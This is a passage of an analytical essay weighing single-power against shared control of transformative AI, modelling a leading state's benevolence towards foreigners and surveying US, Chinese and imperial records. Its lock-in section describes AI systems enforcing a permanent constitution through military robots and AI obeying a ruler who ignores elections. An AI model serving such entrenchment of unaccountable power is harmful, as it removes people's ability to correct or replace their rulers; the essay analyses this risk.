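The scores also depend on how value is measured. An arrangement in which easygoers gave everyone on Earth a long and comfortable life would score close to zero if there were no bodhisattvas to settle distant galaxies. That will seem reasonable to many supporters of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a central moral consideration today. Someone mainly concerned with the eight billion people now alive can learn little from the scores.

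### Counting people instead of countries

The model counts the people who hold power, regardless of their country. If American voters really controlled a dominant United States, more than a hundred million people would hold power, and adding Chinese voters would hardly change the score. If two dictators divided the world between them, the expected value would be 0.0002. The model is therefore a much better argument against a coup than against national dominance as such. Forethought also concludes that coups by small groups are an especially important form of concentration to prevent.

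However, voters do not hold power in the way the model assumes. Each powerholder in the model has their own resources, so one bodhisattva among a million easygoers can settle a galaxy. As a voter, the same person would have only one vote among a million, and the government would follow a single policy towards foreigners. If the government controls all the advanced AI, that policy may matter more than the variety of opinions among its voters.

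The powerholders in the model also differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but a nation's rulers are more alike. They often went to the same universities, belong to the same party and depend on the same voters. If a thousand officials run a dominant state but all share one set of values, they count as one draw, and the expected value is 0.0001 instead of 0.091. If they belong to ten factions with independent values, it is 0.001. Forethought acknowledges the problem and thinks it is most serious for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to have similar backgrounds.

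Citizens of one country may disagree about religion, taxes and the purpose of life but agree that their own country should come first. Several hundred million of them might hold no more diverse views on how to treat foreigners than a few dozen people from different countries. Shared control gives some power to people outside the leading state, who need not be altruistic to object when that state ignores their interests.

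Power within a country might also become more concentrated. Stefan Torges of Forethought warned in November 2026 that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to obey a president who ignores an election, but AI systems doing their work might obey. Someone who supports a nation's dominance because it is a democracy therefore needs to consider whether it would remain one.

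### What one power could do better

One-power control would end the arms race between states, so the single power could take as long as it liked over safety tests. Under shared control, each government may fear that others are secretly building better weapons, and it may skip tests to keep up. Every government might prefer a slower pace and still be afraid to slow down first. This raises the risk of war and of accidents, including extinction from misaligned AI.

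A single power would probably also be better than shared control at preventing the spread of cheap weapons of mass destruction. If AI makes it easy to design a deadly virus, and the cost of training such an AI keeps falling, more people will be able to train one. Defences might not keep up, since a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack and an attacker needs only one that works. Somebody would then have to control access to the most dangerous systems and stop anyone who tried to build them without permission.

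The chance that sharing ends in disaster, *c*, should account for the number of states with access. Suppose each state has a 1% chance per year of letting such a weapon escape. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one escape is 26% with one state and 78% with five.

But people can share political control of a weapon without each having one, as the citizens of a democracy do with its nuclear arsenal. Several states could likewise give one agency the task of guarding dangerous AI and require their joint consent for its major decisions. Some enforcement also works between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the 1960s to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although neither would have accepted rule by the other. Shared control would still involve coercion, because such an agency would need real power over states and companies that refused to comply.

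A single power could also act faster. If a new disease were spreading, it could order a response while a council of states was still arguing about who should pay. Speed is most valuable when the right response is obvious. When it isn't, the people who slow a decision down may know what is wrong with it, and people in other countries would often be the first to notice that a plan was bad for them.

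The advantages of having no rivals begin only after one state has won. A state that claims to be ending the arms race therefore has to count the haste and attacks that its own bid may provoke, which are part of *r*. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes why the United States might be tempted to make such a bid: its current advantage could allow it to take control and spread Enlightenment values worldwide, but the opportunity may disappear if China catches up or sabotages the effort. Taking control in this way would conflict with those values, which include government by consent and tolerance of different views.

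### Worse rulers and permanent mistakes

The calculations with a random ruler may overstate the value of one-power control, because people who win power struggles are not a random sample. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that likely global dictators are disproportionately sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic, and that they would be more likely than the average person to do something like torture enemies for entertainment. If one power in ten is good, but only one in twenty of those that win sole control is, then one-power control is worth 0.05. Under the square-root assumption, sharing control would then be better unless it had more than an 84% chance of ending in ruin.

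This argument is strongest against individuals who seize power. An elected government might come to lead in AI because its country has good universities and cheap electricity, which is little evidence of its leaders' characters. There is more reason to suspect a state that tries to dominate every other state, and the officials who rise to the top in that effort. The same officials might represent the state on a joint body, but there they would need other people's agreement.

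Competition from other countries also helps people find and correct mistakes. Citizens can compare their country with its neighbours, and officials whose policies fail have to explain why other countries are doing better. A world government or a single dominant state would no longer face that pressure. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that a dictator never has to listen to an opposing view. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that people with unchecked power have often committed atrocities, and that those who gain it through AI would probably use AI to keep it.

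Losing the ability to replace bad governments might lower the chance of having a good one. Suppose that each new government has a 32% chance of being good, and that people keep good governments and replace bad ones. The chance of having a good government rises to 54% after one round of replacement and 69% after two. If the first government stays forever, the chance remains 32%. The gain depends on people replacing bad governments more readily than good ones, which they don't always do.

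*Lock-in* is a state in which values or rulers become very hard to change. Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died, lost wars or failed to control their successors. AI could remove these limits. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, then put that system in charge of all military and police robots. Copies in many places would protect the system from destruction. If a working copy changed as it learned, the original could check whether that copy was still loyal.

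Rulers might also live indefinitely, or leave AI copies of themselves in office. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his mind. Later generations might not want to rebel, because the rulers could design new AI beings, and perhaps children, to approve of them.

None of this technology has to exist when a state first takes control. A government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to develop the means to secure it for twenty more, and then use those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". One-power control is not certain to be permanent, because a dictator might still choose to step down or reconsider. But leaders who sincerely intend to step down after the emergency have to resist the argument, each time they could do so, that someone worse might replace them.

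Lock-in makes any government last, whether good or bad. An impartialist who is confident in the initial choice of government may therefore see permanence as protection against future fascists. The objection is that we have made serious moral mistakes before, usually without realising it, and a permanent constitution would preserve any that its drafters had not noticed.

Sharing control does not remove this danger. If new technology made defence much easier than attack, the states in power at the time might keep that power indefinitely. Two powers could also sign a treaty and have AI systems in both countries enforce it forever. A permanent treaty between the United States and China might prevent a war, but people in other countries, such as Kenya, would have no more say in it than in a constitution written by one of the two.

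## The impartial case for backing the most benevolent power

A Kenyan who will have no say over transformative AI may still care a great deal about which country controls it. An impartial person ranks outcomes by how well people's lives go, whichever state governs them. If state A would use dominance better than state B, then anyone who counts people equally, including B's citizens, has reason to hope that A leads, and B's officials ought to help A if they can. Refusing to take sides in order to be fair to both states gives weight to states instead of people.

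A might care much more about its own citizens than about anyone else and still be the best ruler available. The premise that national priority lowers expected welfare would then be false, unless A could both win and share more equally. Proposals for a democratic lead, such as the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* recommends, rely on a version of this argument.

### Benevolence as a weight

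A power's *benevolence*, *w*, is the weight it gives in practice to a foreigner's interests relative to a citizen's. At *w* = 1 it treats everyone alike, and at *w* = 0 it ignores foreigners.

Suppose one state controls a large windfall from AI, and each person's welfare is the logarithm of what they receive. The state chooses the division that maximises its citizens' total welfare plus *w* times foreigners' total welfare. If each citizen receives *c* and each foreigner *f*, one more dollar for a citizen adds 1/*c* to this sum, and one more dollar for a foreigner adds *w*/*f*. The state can't improve the division once these are equal, which happens when *f* = *wc*. Each foreigner therefore receives *w* times what a citizen receives. If citizens are a fraction *p* of humanity, the share of the windfall that goes abroad is

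*w*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

For a state with 4% of the world's people and a *w* of 0.1, that is 0.096/0.136, or about 71%. The table gives other cases. Its fourth column shows the percentage of the windfall that would produce the same total welfare if it were shared equally among everyone in the world.

| *w* | Share sent abroad (state with 4% of humanity) | Each foreigner's amount, relative to an equal share | Equal split that does as much good | Share sent abroad (state with 17% of humanity) |
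|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 96% | 99% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 74% | 81% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On this measure, rule by a government that counts a foreigner as a tenth of a citizen would do over three times as much good as rule by one that counts a foreigner as a hundredth, though most people would call even the first government selfish. Small differences in *w* therefore matter a great deal, and this is the best reason to care which of two selfish states wins.

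B's citizens might still lose money by backing A. If B has 17% of humanity and a *w* of 0.01, each of its citizens gets 5.6 times an equal share of the windfall under B's rule. Under an A with 4% of humanity and a *w* of 0.1, each gets 0.74 of an equal share. Their reason to prefer A is moral, and few of them may act on it. A Kenyan also has a self-interested reason, because she would get about 13 times as much from A as from B.

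The figures depend on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. At η = 2, a state with a *w* of 0.01 sends 71% abroad instead of 19%, because more money would do little for its own citizens. At η = 0.5, even a state with a *w* of 0.1 sends only 19%.

They also assume that the windfall dwarfs what people already had. After a smaller one, a weakly benevolent government may share nothing. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion windfall, citizens of the richer group began with $60,000 a year and everyone else with $12,000. A government with a *w* of 0.1 would send nothing abroad, because even if its citizens kept everything, they would have $89,412 each, and foreigners would already have more than a tenth of that. It would begin to share only when the windfall passed about $20 trillion. A government with a *w* of 0.01 would begin only at about $388 trillion, more than three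 times the world's income before AI. But if AI made the world economy 75 times as large, even that government would raise every foreigner's income to about $206,000 a year.

Because *w* is a ratio, it can be the same for a government that treats everyone well and one that neglects everyone equally. It also leaves out independence. A state can be generous to foreigners with its money and still decide how they live.

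### Estimating the weight

Foreign aid offers one way to estimate *w*. *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) uses data on 118 countries to model the income tax that a world planner would set if borders made no difference. Under that tax, the average American would send $16,432 a year abroad. In 1998, the US government gave $33 per American in aid. The gap implies that American policymakers either value foreigners much less than Americans or expect most of the money to be wasted. Aid figures can't separate these explanations, so the paper calculates the product of the weight on foreigners and the share of aid that isn't wasted. It was 0.16 for foreigners on average and as low as 1/2000 for people in the poorest countries. The product is lower for poorer recipients because a dollar would do them more good, so it takes a lower value to explain why Americans don't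 send more.

In the windfall model, a *w* of 0.16 would send 79% of the money abroad and a *w* of 1/2000 about 1%, so both optimists and pessimists about American rule could cite the paper. *Allocating global aid to maximize utility* quotes a later version of the paper's abstract, which adds that voluntary aid has a free-rider problem because each rich country can leave the giving to others. A state that controlled the whole windfall could not rely on other donors, so it might give more than its aid record suggests.

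The United States gave 0.10% of its national income in foreign aid in 1998, the lowest share among 21 donor countries, which together gave 0.24%. The figures are old, but by this measure the most benevolent power would be some other rich democracy. An American official who sincerely wants the most benevolent power to lead should want to know whether the United States could help that country do so, or at least give it a veto.

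Surveys of ordinary people give a different picture of both China and the West. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a stranger and, for instance, a relative, a neighbour or someone of the same religion. The two recipients had the same standard of living. In another question, respondents divided the money between a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world. Strangers received about 26% on average in China, the same as in India and Israel, and 46% in Ethiopia. With logarithmic utility, those splits imply that people gave a stranger's welfare about 0.35 and 0.85 times the weight of the other person's. The averages include choices about family and friends, so they don't isolate the weight on foreigners.

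People in rich Western countries were not unusually generous to strangers. But Cappelen and colleagues found that experience of democracy predicted generosity, both across age groups who had lived under it for different lengths of time and across migrants from different countries. This gives some support to the view that democracies would rule more kindly. The evidence about governments is weaker, because respondents were dividing imaginary money that they couldn't keep. The past behavior of dominant powers is a better guide, if people can judge their own country's record fairly.

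### Three claims about a leading state

People who say that the better state should win may be making any of these claims:

1. A would rule the world better than B.
2. A's rule would be better than shared control.
3. Pursuing the lead is A's best policy once rivals have reacted to it.

Evidence that A is more benevolent than B supports preferring A's rule to B's, but not to shared control. If A has a *w* of 0.1, its rule does as much good as an equal split of 81% of the windfall. If shared control would divide the windfall equally but lose a tenth of it to quarrels and delay, 90% would be left to share, and shared control would be better than A's rule. If it lost a quarter, A's rule would be better. This comparison doesn't depend on B's benevolence, so no amount of evidence about B's cruelty can settle it.

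Even if A's rule would be the best outcome of all, trying for it may be a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A's rule is worth 60, shared control 50, B's rule 20 and a catastrophe 0. If A tries to win, B hurries or attacks, so there is a 50% chance that A wins, a 20% chance that B wins and a 30% chance of catastrophe, for an expected value of 34. If A offers to share control instead, there is a 70% chance of shared control, a 20% chance that B cheats and wins, and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The expected value is then 39, so A should make the offer. But if the offer had only a 30% chance of leading to shared control and a 60% chance of ending in B's victory, its expected value would be 27, and A should try to win. If the chance of catastrophe after an offer stays at 10%, the offer is better when its chance of leading to shared control is above about 53%.

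Officials also rarely get to choose the winner. Erich Grunewald made this point in reply to Tomás B.'s LessWrong forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025). (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG the US government, and AGI artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual work that people can.) Grunewald thought a typical choice was between China developing AGI six to twelve months after the United States and developing it three to six months after. In the example, a policy that raised A's chance of winning by five percentage points at B's expense would be worth 2 units. Advocates who cite the full 40-unit difference between A's rule and B's greatly overstate what such a policy achieves.

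### A utilitarian comparison of the United States and China

OscarD (2025), the reader who had discussed variance with MacAskill, compared the United States and China in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked whether his own support for the United States was merely selfish. He isn't American, but he has many American friends. He took a fairly utilitarian view and gave no independent weight to democracy or human rights.

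He thought some familiar objections to the CCP would matter less in a very long future. The party persecutes Tibetans and Uyghurs, but most of the trillions of people who might live under it would be culturally Han Chinese. It might also allow more free speech once superintelligent AI made rebellion impossible, though he admitted that secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control. AI might make central planning efficient enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He tentatively expected average welfare to be fairly high.

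Persecution is also evidence about the rulers, but he counts it only as a harm, and a small one next to trillions of lives. A government that persecutes minorities at home may give little weight to outsiders, and a Kenyan would learn more from how it treats those minorities than from the number of people affected.

OscarD preferred an American lead mainly because he thought the best futures would require moral progress. He believed that concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals had mostly spread from the West, and that pluralistic societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. He blamed China's political system more than its culture, since Taiwan has a similar heritage and does much better. He thought a Chinese-led world might be pleasant but would miss most of the value that a freer one could discover. This argument hardly involves *w*, because two states could give foreigners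 the same weight and one could still be much better at finding out what is good for them.

He also expected a Chinese lead to be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly, while a large American lead could leave time for safety work. He thought the effect on the risk of war was unclear. He concluded that "a US lead is good" and that this supported denying China computing power. He told a commenter he was fairly confident that a US lead was better by his own values, but quite uncertain how much better. *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to develop AGI before China does?*, an earlier discussion on the same forum, adds that the comparison matters only if engineers at least partly succeed in making AI follow human values.

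Several commenters disagreed. Wei Dai pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is also more common in the West, and thought he might slightly prefer a Chinese-led future, though he considered both extremely risky. In February 2026, David Althaus replied with a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, eternal punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. The researchers had excluded almost two thirds of the sample, mostly for careless or dishonest answers, and Wei Dai suspected that the remaining Chinese data were still noisier than the American data. Clare Harris, Althaus's co-author on the survey, replied that the main result was much the same without the exclusions. Whichever country has the higher rate, the figures are a reason to doubt that either public's values should govern everyone permanently.

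Other comments concerned quality of life. Arepo pointed out that China ranks 68th of 147 countries in the World Happiness Report, with a score of 5.9 compared with Taiwan's 6.7 and Indonesia's 5.6. He added that China's government might well be worse for welfare than most liberal democracies, but that the tension caused by trying to stop China from winning did even more harm. OscarD partly agreed, replying that making China more liberal might be desirable but not worth the geopolitical harm. OscarD's post supports the claim that the United States would rule better than China, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that pursuing the lead is the best policy, since that depends on how China responds.

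### The case for China

Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked in April 2025 why people who expect AI to serve a great power's national interest also assume that American AI would be better for him. Some answers reversed the usual assumption.

On redistribution, a commenter called sammyboiz expected American billionaires to keep the gains while everyone else survived on a basic income at best, and thought the CCP more likely to share. Jackson Wagner replied in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* that Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and in recessions has preferred investing in strategic industries to helping consumers. Americans, meanwhile, could vote for a very different economic system if AI took their jobs. Both sides were mostly discussing how each government would treat its own people. That matters directly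 to the roughly one fifth of humanity who are American or Chinese, but a party that shares everything among Chinese citizens could still have a *w* of 0.

Another answer was that Americans are more likely to impose their values. A commenter called Ben imagined a Chinese AI that thinks Confucian ideas suit China and leaves foreigners to their inferior philosophies as long as they pose no threat. An American AI might believe democracy is right for everyone and feel obliged to spread it. Ben found American values more appealing, but thought that treating them as universal made it more likely that one power would dominate the world. A high *w* therefore has a drawback, because a power that cares about foreigners but misjudges their interests has a stronger motive to interfere than one that doesn't care. The reply is that indifference is also dangerous, since the Chinese AI in Ben's example would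 want foreigners to remain weak.

A third answer relied on the party's wish to stay in power. MattJ suggested that autocrats might restrict superintelligent AI because they fear any opponent. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, posted on LessWrong in June 2026, develops the idea, arguing that a government obsessed with control might treat a data centre full of artificial geniuses as an invasion. Its evidence is that China refused Nvidia's H200 chips after the US lifted its ban on selling them, and publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Both choices slow Chinese AI companies. But the refusal also helps Chinese chipmakers, and may show only that officials expect transformative AI to arrive later. The essay also warns that local officials might hide a dangerous fault, as at Chernobyl, and another LessWrong commenter recalled that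 the Soviet Union took great risks with biological weapons. If the party did stop a dangerous system, foreigners would benefit whether or not it cared about them.

Grunewald gave reasons to resist these arguments. Censorship makes the world less likely to hear about accidents in a Chinese programme, and American courts, journalists and voters have some power to stop a reckless project or an attempt to seize control. His reasons are good as long as the courts, journalists and voters keep that power.

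### Benevolence that changes

A comparison of two states' values today may be out of date by the time one of them wins. Thane Ruthenis argued in the LessWrong thread that earlier American administrations might have kept behaving roughly democratically out of habit, even with overwhelming AI power, but that the current one deliberately erodes the limits on what it can do. Objecting to OscarD, a commenter called titotal pointed out that Chinese leaders' outlook has also changed greatly several times in the past century. OscarD replied that superintelligent AI could let rulers fix their values in place.

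Suppose a country alternates between governments with a *w* of 0.5 and governments with a *w* of 0.01, and whichever is in office when the country gains a decisive strategic advantage keeps control. The average *w* is about 0.26, which would send 86% of the windfall abroad. But the first kind of government would send 92% and the second 19%, so the expected share is about 56%. An advocate who relies on the country's average benevolence therefore overestimates how much it would send abroad. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* made a related point, that an American victory might put whoever holds office at that moment in charge, rather than democracy.

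Victory may also change how a state behaves. A government that needs foreign markets, chips, military bases or votes at the United Nations has selfish reasons to treat foreigners well. Its *w* in practice might be 0.1 even if it would be 0.01 without those reasons. Once it dominates everyone, those reasons disappear, and the share it sends abroad would fall from 71% to 19% even though its values haven't changed. Observers who measure a state's benevolence while it still has rivals are therefore likely to overestimate it.

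Rulers could also become kinder once their power is secure. The commenter enterthewoods argued that dictators often oppress people because they have to. He added that after AI had created enormous wealth, almost anyone would give away the small fraction needed to make the world a good place to live, though he called this "more of a hope than a solution". Fear of losing power might explain why a government censors its own citizens, but a secure government would still need a reason to help people abroad.

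A gradual decline in *w* would be harder to notice. If *w* began at 0.1 and halved every ten years, the share going abroad would fall from 71% to about 19% after 33 years and 2% after 66. One possible cause is the loss of democracy at home. The survey of 60 countries suggests that living under democracy makes people more generous to strangers. If so, generations raised after a state's AI systems had made elections meaningless could be less generous. By then foreigners would have no way to press their claims, and citizens who might have done so for them would no longer have a meaningful vote.

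## How dominant powers have treated foreigners

Aid budgets and surveys show how generous governments and voters are when foreigners can still bargain, retaliate or turn to someone else. Some states have had whole countries at their mercy, which is closer to control by a single power. Their conduct is evidence about *w*, the weight on foreigners' interests, but it is easy to misuse because anyone can pick cases that make dominant powers look monstrous or kind.

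### Choosing the cases

To avoid this, we can set the conditions for including a case before looking at the results. The stronger state must have been able to impose its will without much loss to itself, and no rival or court could have stopped it. Few cases fully meet both conditions, though Britain in nineteenth-century India comes close. The United States had the only atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but it faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe, so its behaviour then deserves less weight.

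Cases in which a dominant power left a weaker neighbor alone are also evidence. The United States has had the power to conquer Canada for more than a century and has not tried. Historians write more about massacres than about peaceful borders, so a list of cases drawn from history books probably overstates how often dominant powers were cruel, although it also misses some victims who left no records.

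### Empires

In 1873 the rains failed in Bihar, in British India. Sir Richard Temple, who ran the relief effort, imported rice from Burma, and very few people starved. His superiors criticised him for extravagance. When a larger famine struck southern India in 1876, the government sent Temple to keep costs down, and he cut the ration for men on relief works to about a pound of grain a day. Merchants went on exporting grain, and more than five million people died in two years. The second famine would have cost more to relieve, but Temple's work in Bihar had already shown that the government knew how to relieve a famine.

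Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Churchill's War Cabinet refused or cut back several requests for grain shipments, while rationing kept people in Britain fed. Ministers were short of ships and fighting a world war, so this famine is weaker evidence of indifference than the famine of the 1870s.

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. He had promised to protect Africans from slave traders. His agents took hostages and burned villages to make people collect rubber, and soldiers cut off hands to account for the cartridges they had used. Estimates of the fall in population range from about one million to ten million, because nobody took a census until long afterwards. Missionaries, journalists and foreign governments campaigned against Leopold until Belgium took the colony from him.

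Non-Western empires have varied similarly in how they treated foreigners. Imperial Japan built railways and improved public health in Taiwan, and life expectancy rose. Its leaders later promised to free Asia from Western rule, but their war in China killed more than ten million people. In Vietnam, the Japanese and French authorities requisitioned rice, and between 400,000 and two million people starved to death in 1944 and 1945.

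After the Second World War the Soviet Union took roughly $14 billion worth of goods and equipment out of Eastern Europe, about as much as the United States put into Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. Soviet troops killed some 2,500 Hungarians when they crushed the uprising of 1956. In later decades the Soviet Union sold its satellites cheap oil, but partly to keep their governments stable, so Soviet leaders may not have cared any more about Hungarians than before. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let these countries leave Soviet control, although he had enough troops to stop them.

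China's army entered Tibet in 1950 and put down a revolt in 1959. The Tibetan government in exile says that 1.2 million Tibetans died because of Chinese rule. Many historians doubt that figure, and outsiders can't check it in Chinese archives. According to official Chinese figures, life expectancy has doubled since 1951, and Beijing pays for most of the regional budget. It also controls religious appointments, and UN experts warned in 2023 that about a million Tibetan children were in state boarding schools that taught mainly in Mandarin. Tibet is an awkward test of *w*, because Beijing regards Tibetans as citizens. Some of them starved during the Great Leap Forward, but so did tens of millions of Han Chinese. The case does show that the party gives people who never agreed to its rule money and health care, but very little say in how they are governed.

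Independent neighbours have fared better. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam in a month-long war that killed tens of thousands, but it has fought no full-scale war since. It has used its coastguard against Philippine boats and rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling in the Philippines' favour. But American forces are stationed nearby and several neighbours have American defence guarantees, so we can't tell how China would behave if nobody could stop it.

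### The United States after 1945

American bombers killed several hundred thousand Japanese civilians in 1945. Within months of the surrender, the United States was shipping food to Japan. During an occupation of almost seven years, American officials gave women the vote, drafted a democratic constitution and moved about a third of the country's farmland from landlords to tenants. They also censored the press, and the United States kept Okinawa until 1972. The Japanese could do little to stop either the bombing or the reforms. The main difference was that they were no longer the enemy. This suggests that a single state's *w* can vary as much between war and peace as *w* varies between empires.

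Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952. That was roughly 1% of American national income each year, about ten times the share that goes to foreign aid now. But western Europeans already had about half the average American income. A government guided only by equal concern for foreigners would have sent far more to India, where average income was about a fifteenth of the American level. Washington chose Europe largely because it feared that hungry voters there would turn to communism. The plan did a great deal of good, but it is stronger evidence that competition with a rival can lead a state to help foreigners than that the United States had a high *w*.

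The United States also refrained from using its nuclear monopoly to dictate terms to the world. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, though it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, American and British planes flew in food and coal. Some of this restraint was prudence. The American arsenal held about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, which might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union, and the Red Army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe.

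American leaders showed less restraint towards weaker states. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched government archives for every American attempt at regime change during the Cold War. She counted 64 covert attempts, about ten times the number of overt ones, and 39 of them failed to replace their targets. According to a passage of the book quoted in The Austrian, the United States wanted foreign leaders who shared its policy preferences.

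These figures count operations, not people harmed. Some covert aid went to opponents of dictatorship, such as Poland's Solidarity movement. But in Guatemala the CIA helped overthrow an elected president in 1954, and the civil war that began six years later killed about 200,000 people. American officials intervened mainly for security, so they might have overthrown fewer governments without a Soviet rival. The same can't be said of the Philippines half a century earlier, where the United States crushed an independence movement as it joined a race for empire. It killed some 200,000 Filipinos, according to the journalist Stephen Kinzer.

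The best evidence of American benevolence is the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush launched in 2003. The United States was then the only superpower, and most of the patients were Africans who could offer it little in return. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) reports that the programme is credited with saving 26 million lives. Even if the true number were half that, few governments have done as much for people outside their borders. All American foreign assistance typically made up about 1% of the federal budget, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID and the deadly impacts* (2026).

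### Income on colonised islands

Someone might defend empires by pointing to their long-run results. The best-known evidence is Feyrer and Sacerdote's *Colonialism and Modern Income* (2009), which found that among islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, those that spent more years as European colonies have higher incomes today.

European powers might have kept the most promising islands longest, which would produce the same pattern even if colonial rule did nothing for income. To account for this, Feyrer and Sacerdote used prevailing winds, which affected how long an island was a colony because sailing ships reached some islands more easily than others. Those winds should have no direct effect on an island's income in the age of steamships and aircraft. The link between colonial rule and income remained. In a 2006 version of the study, they found that years under colonial rule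 after 1700 did more for income than earlier years. An early draft found the link for French, British and Dutch rule but not for Spanish or Portuguese rule.

The study compares longer with shorter colonial rule. All 81 islands in the sample were colonies at some point (Jakiela 2026, *Colonialism*), so the study can't show how they would have done if Europeans had left them alone. Small islands that depend on trade may also differ from a country like India.

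For an impartialist, the larger problem is that income per head today leaves out the people who died. On many Caribbean islands, conquest and disease killed most of the original inhabitants, and planters then brought in enslaved Africans. If 90,000 of an island's 100,000 people die and the other 10,000 end up twice as rich, income per head doubles despite the catastrophe. A full account of welfare would include every life lived on the islands since 1492, the centuries of slavery, and the loss of self-government. The study supports the claim that some kinds of foreign rule left behind useful institutions or trade links, but not the claim that the rulers gave the islanders' interests much weight.

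### Whether democracies spare foreigners

King Leopold II had to answer to a parliament in Belgium, but he ruled the Congo without answering to anyone. The British governments that ruled India during its famines were answerable to Parliament. Foreigners can't vote, but democracy might still protect them if voters object to cruelty done in their name.

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, the political scientist Alexander Downes (2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He found that governments target civilians mainly when they are desperate to win or to limit their own losses, or when they want to annex land and see its inhabitants as a threat. His example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the country.

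In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes reported that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants in a war. They did not appear to kill fewer in recent wars either. This may partly reflect a greater capacity to kill, since democracies tend to be rich and have large air forces. The counts are also rough. Downes puts civilian deaths in twentieth-century wars at 43 to 54 million, and the historian Hew Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, points out that even the civilian toll of the First World War is not known to the nearest million.

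Democracies treated enemy civilians better when they could win easily. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that American-led forces did not need to target civilians deliberately in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because they won quickly. A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI could also expect to win quickly, so it would have less reason to terrorise a population into surrender. The dangerous period would come earlier, when two governments each feared that the other was about to gain such an advantage.

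Voters may not restrain a desperate government. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a survey experiment, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a choice like President Truman's in 1945. In an imaginary war with Iran, respondents could continue a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or order a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56% preferred the nuclear strike. In a separate group, told that conventional bombs would kill the same number of civilians, 67% preferred the air strike. A clear majority would have approved of killing two million Iranians to save the 20,000 soldiers, according to Stanford University (2017).

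Someone who prefers the strike and considers only the deaths gives an Iranian civilian less than a fifth of the weight of an American soldier, or less than a hundredth if the strike would kill two million. These weights are probably too low for foreigners in general. Respondents were judging an enemy country in a war, and some may have wanted to punish it or thought a long invasion would also kill many Iranians. The same respondents would probably give more weight to Kenyans, at least as long as Kenya wasn't resisting the United States.

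Americans showed more concern for Iranian civilians when a real war with Iran began in 2026. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say the Iran War Is Bad for the United States*, 57% said that US leaders had not done enough to limit Iranian civilian casualties. In a Marquette poll reported by Good Morning America, 62% said that bridges and power plants were civilian infrastructure and that the United States should not attack them. But neither question made people choose between Iranian and American lives. Public opposition also did not stop the strikes. More than 1,000 civilians died in about the first week, when 56% of Americans opposed the military action, according to PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds*. *War with No Rally* (2026) notes that President Trump's approval rating began falling again in late July, after several Americans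 had died, though tariffs and other unpopular policies make the cause hard to isolate.

### How quickly aid can stop

Trump paused foreign aid on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration then dissolved USAID, the main American aid agency. According to the OECD (2026), American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, and total aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1%, the largest annual drop on record. The German broadcaster DW reports that the United States now gives the least aid of 34 donor countries relative to the size of its economy.

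Estimates of how many people have died or will die from the aid cuts differ widely. The largest come from two studies of how death rates changed with aid spending. *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths* (UCLA Fielding School of Public Health) describes one from 2025, and *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* (Collins, 2026) describes a later one. The Center for Global Development (2025) instead multiplied the money cut by the number of lives each dollar had been saving. Brooke Nichols of Boston University keeps a running estimate, which Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) cites.

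| Estimate | Cuts covered | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet*, 2025 | USAID | More than 14 million by 2030 |
| *The Lancet Global Health*, 2026 | All major donors | 9.4 million by 2030, or 22.6 million if the cuts go much deeper |
| Center for Global Development, using money spent | US health and humanitarian aid | 0.5 to 1 million in 2025 |
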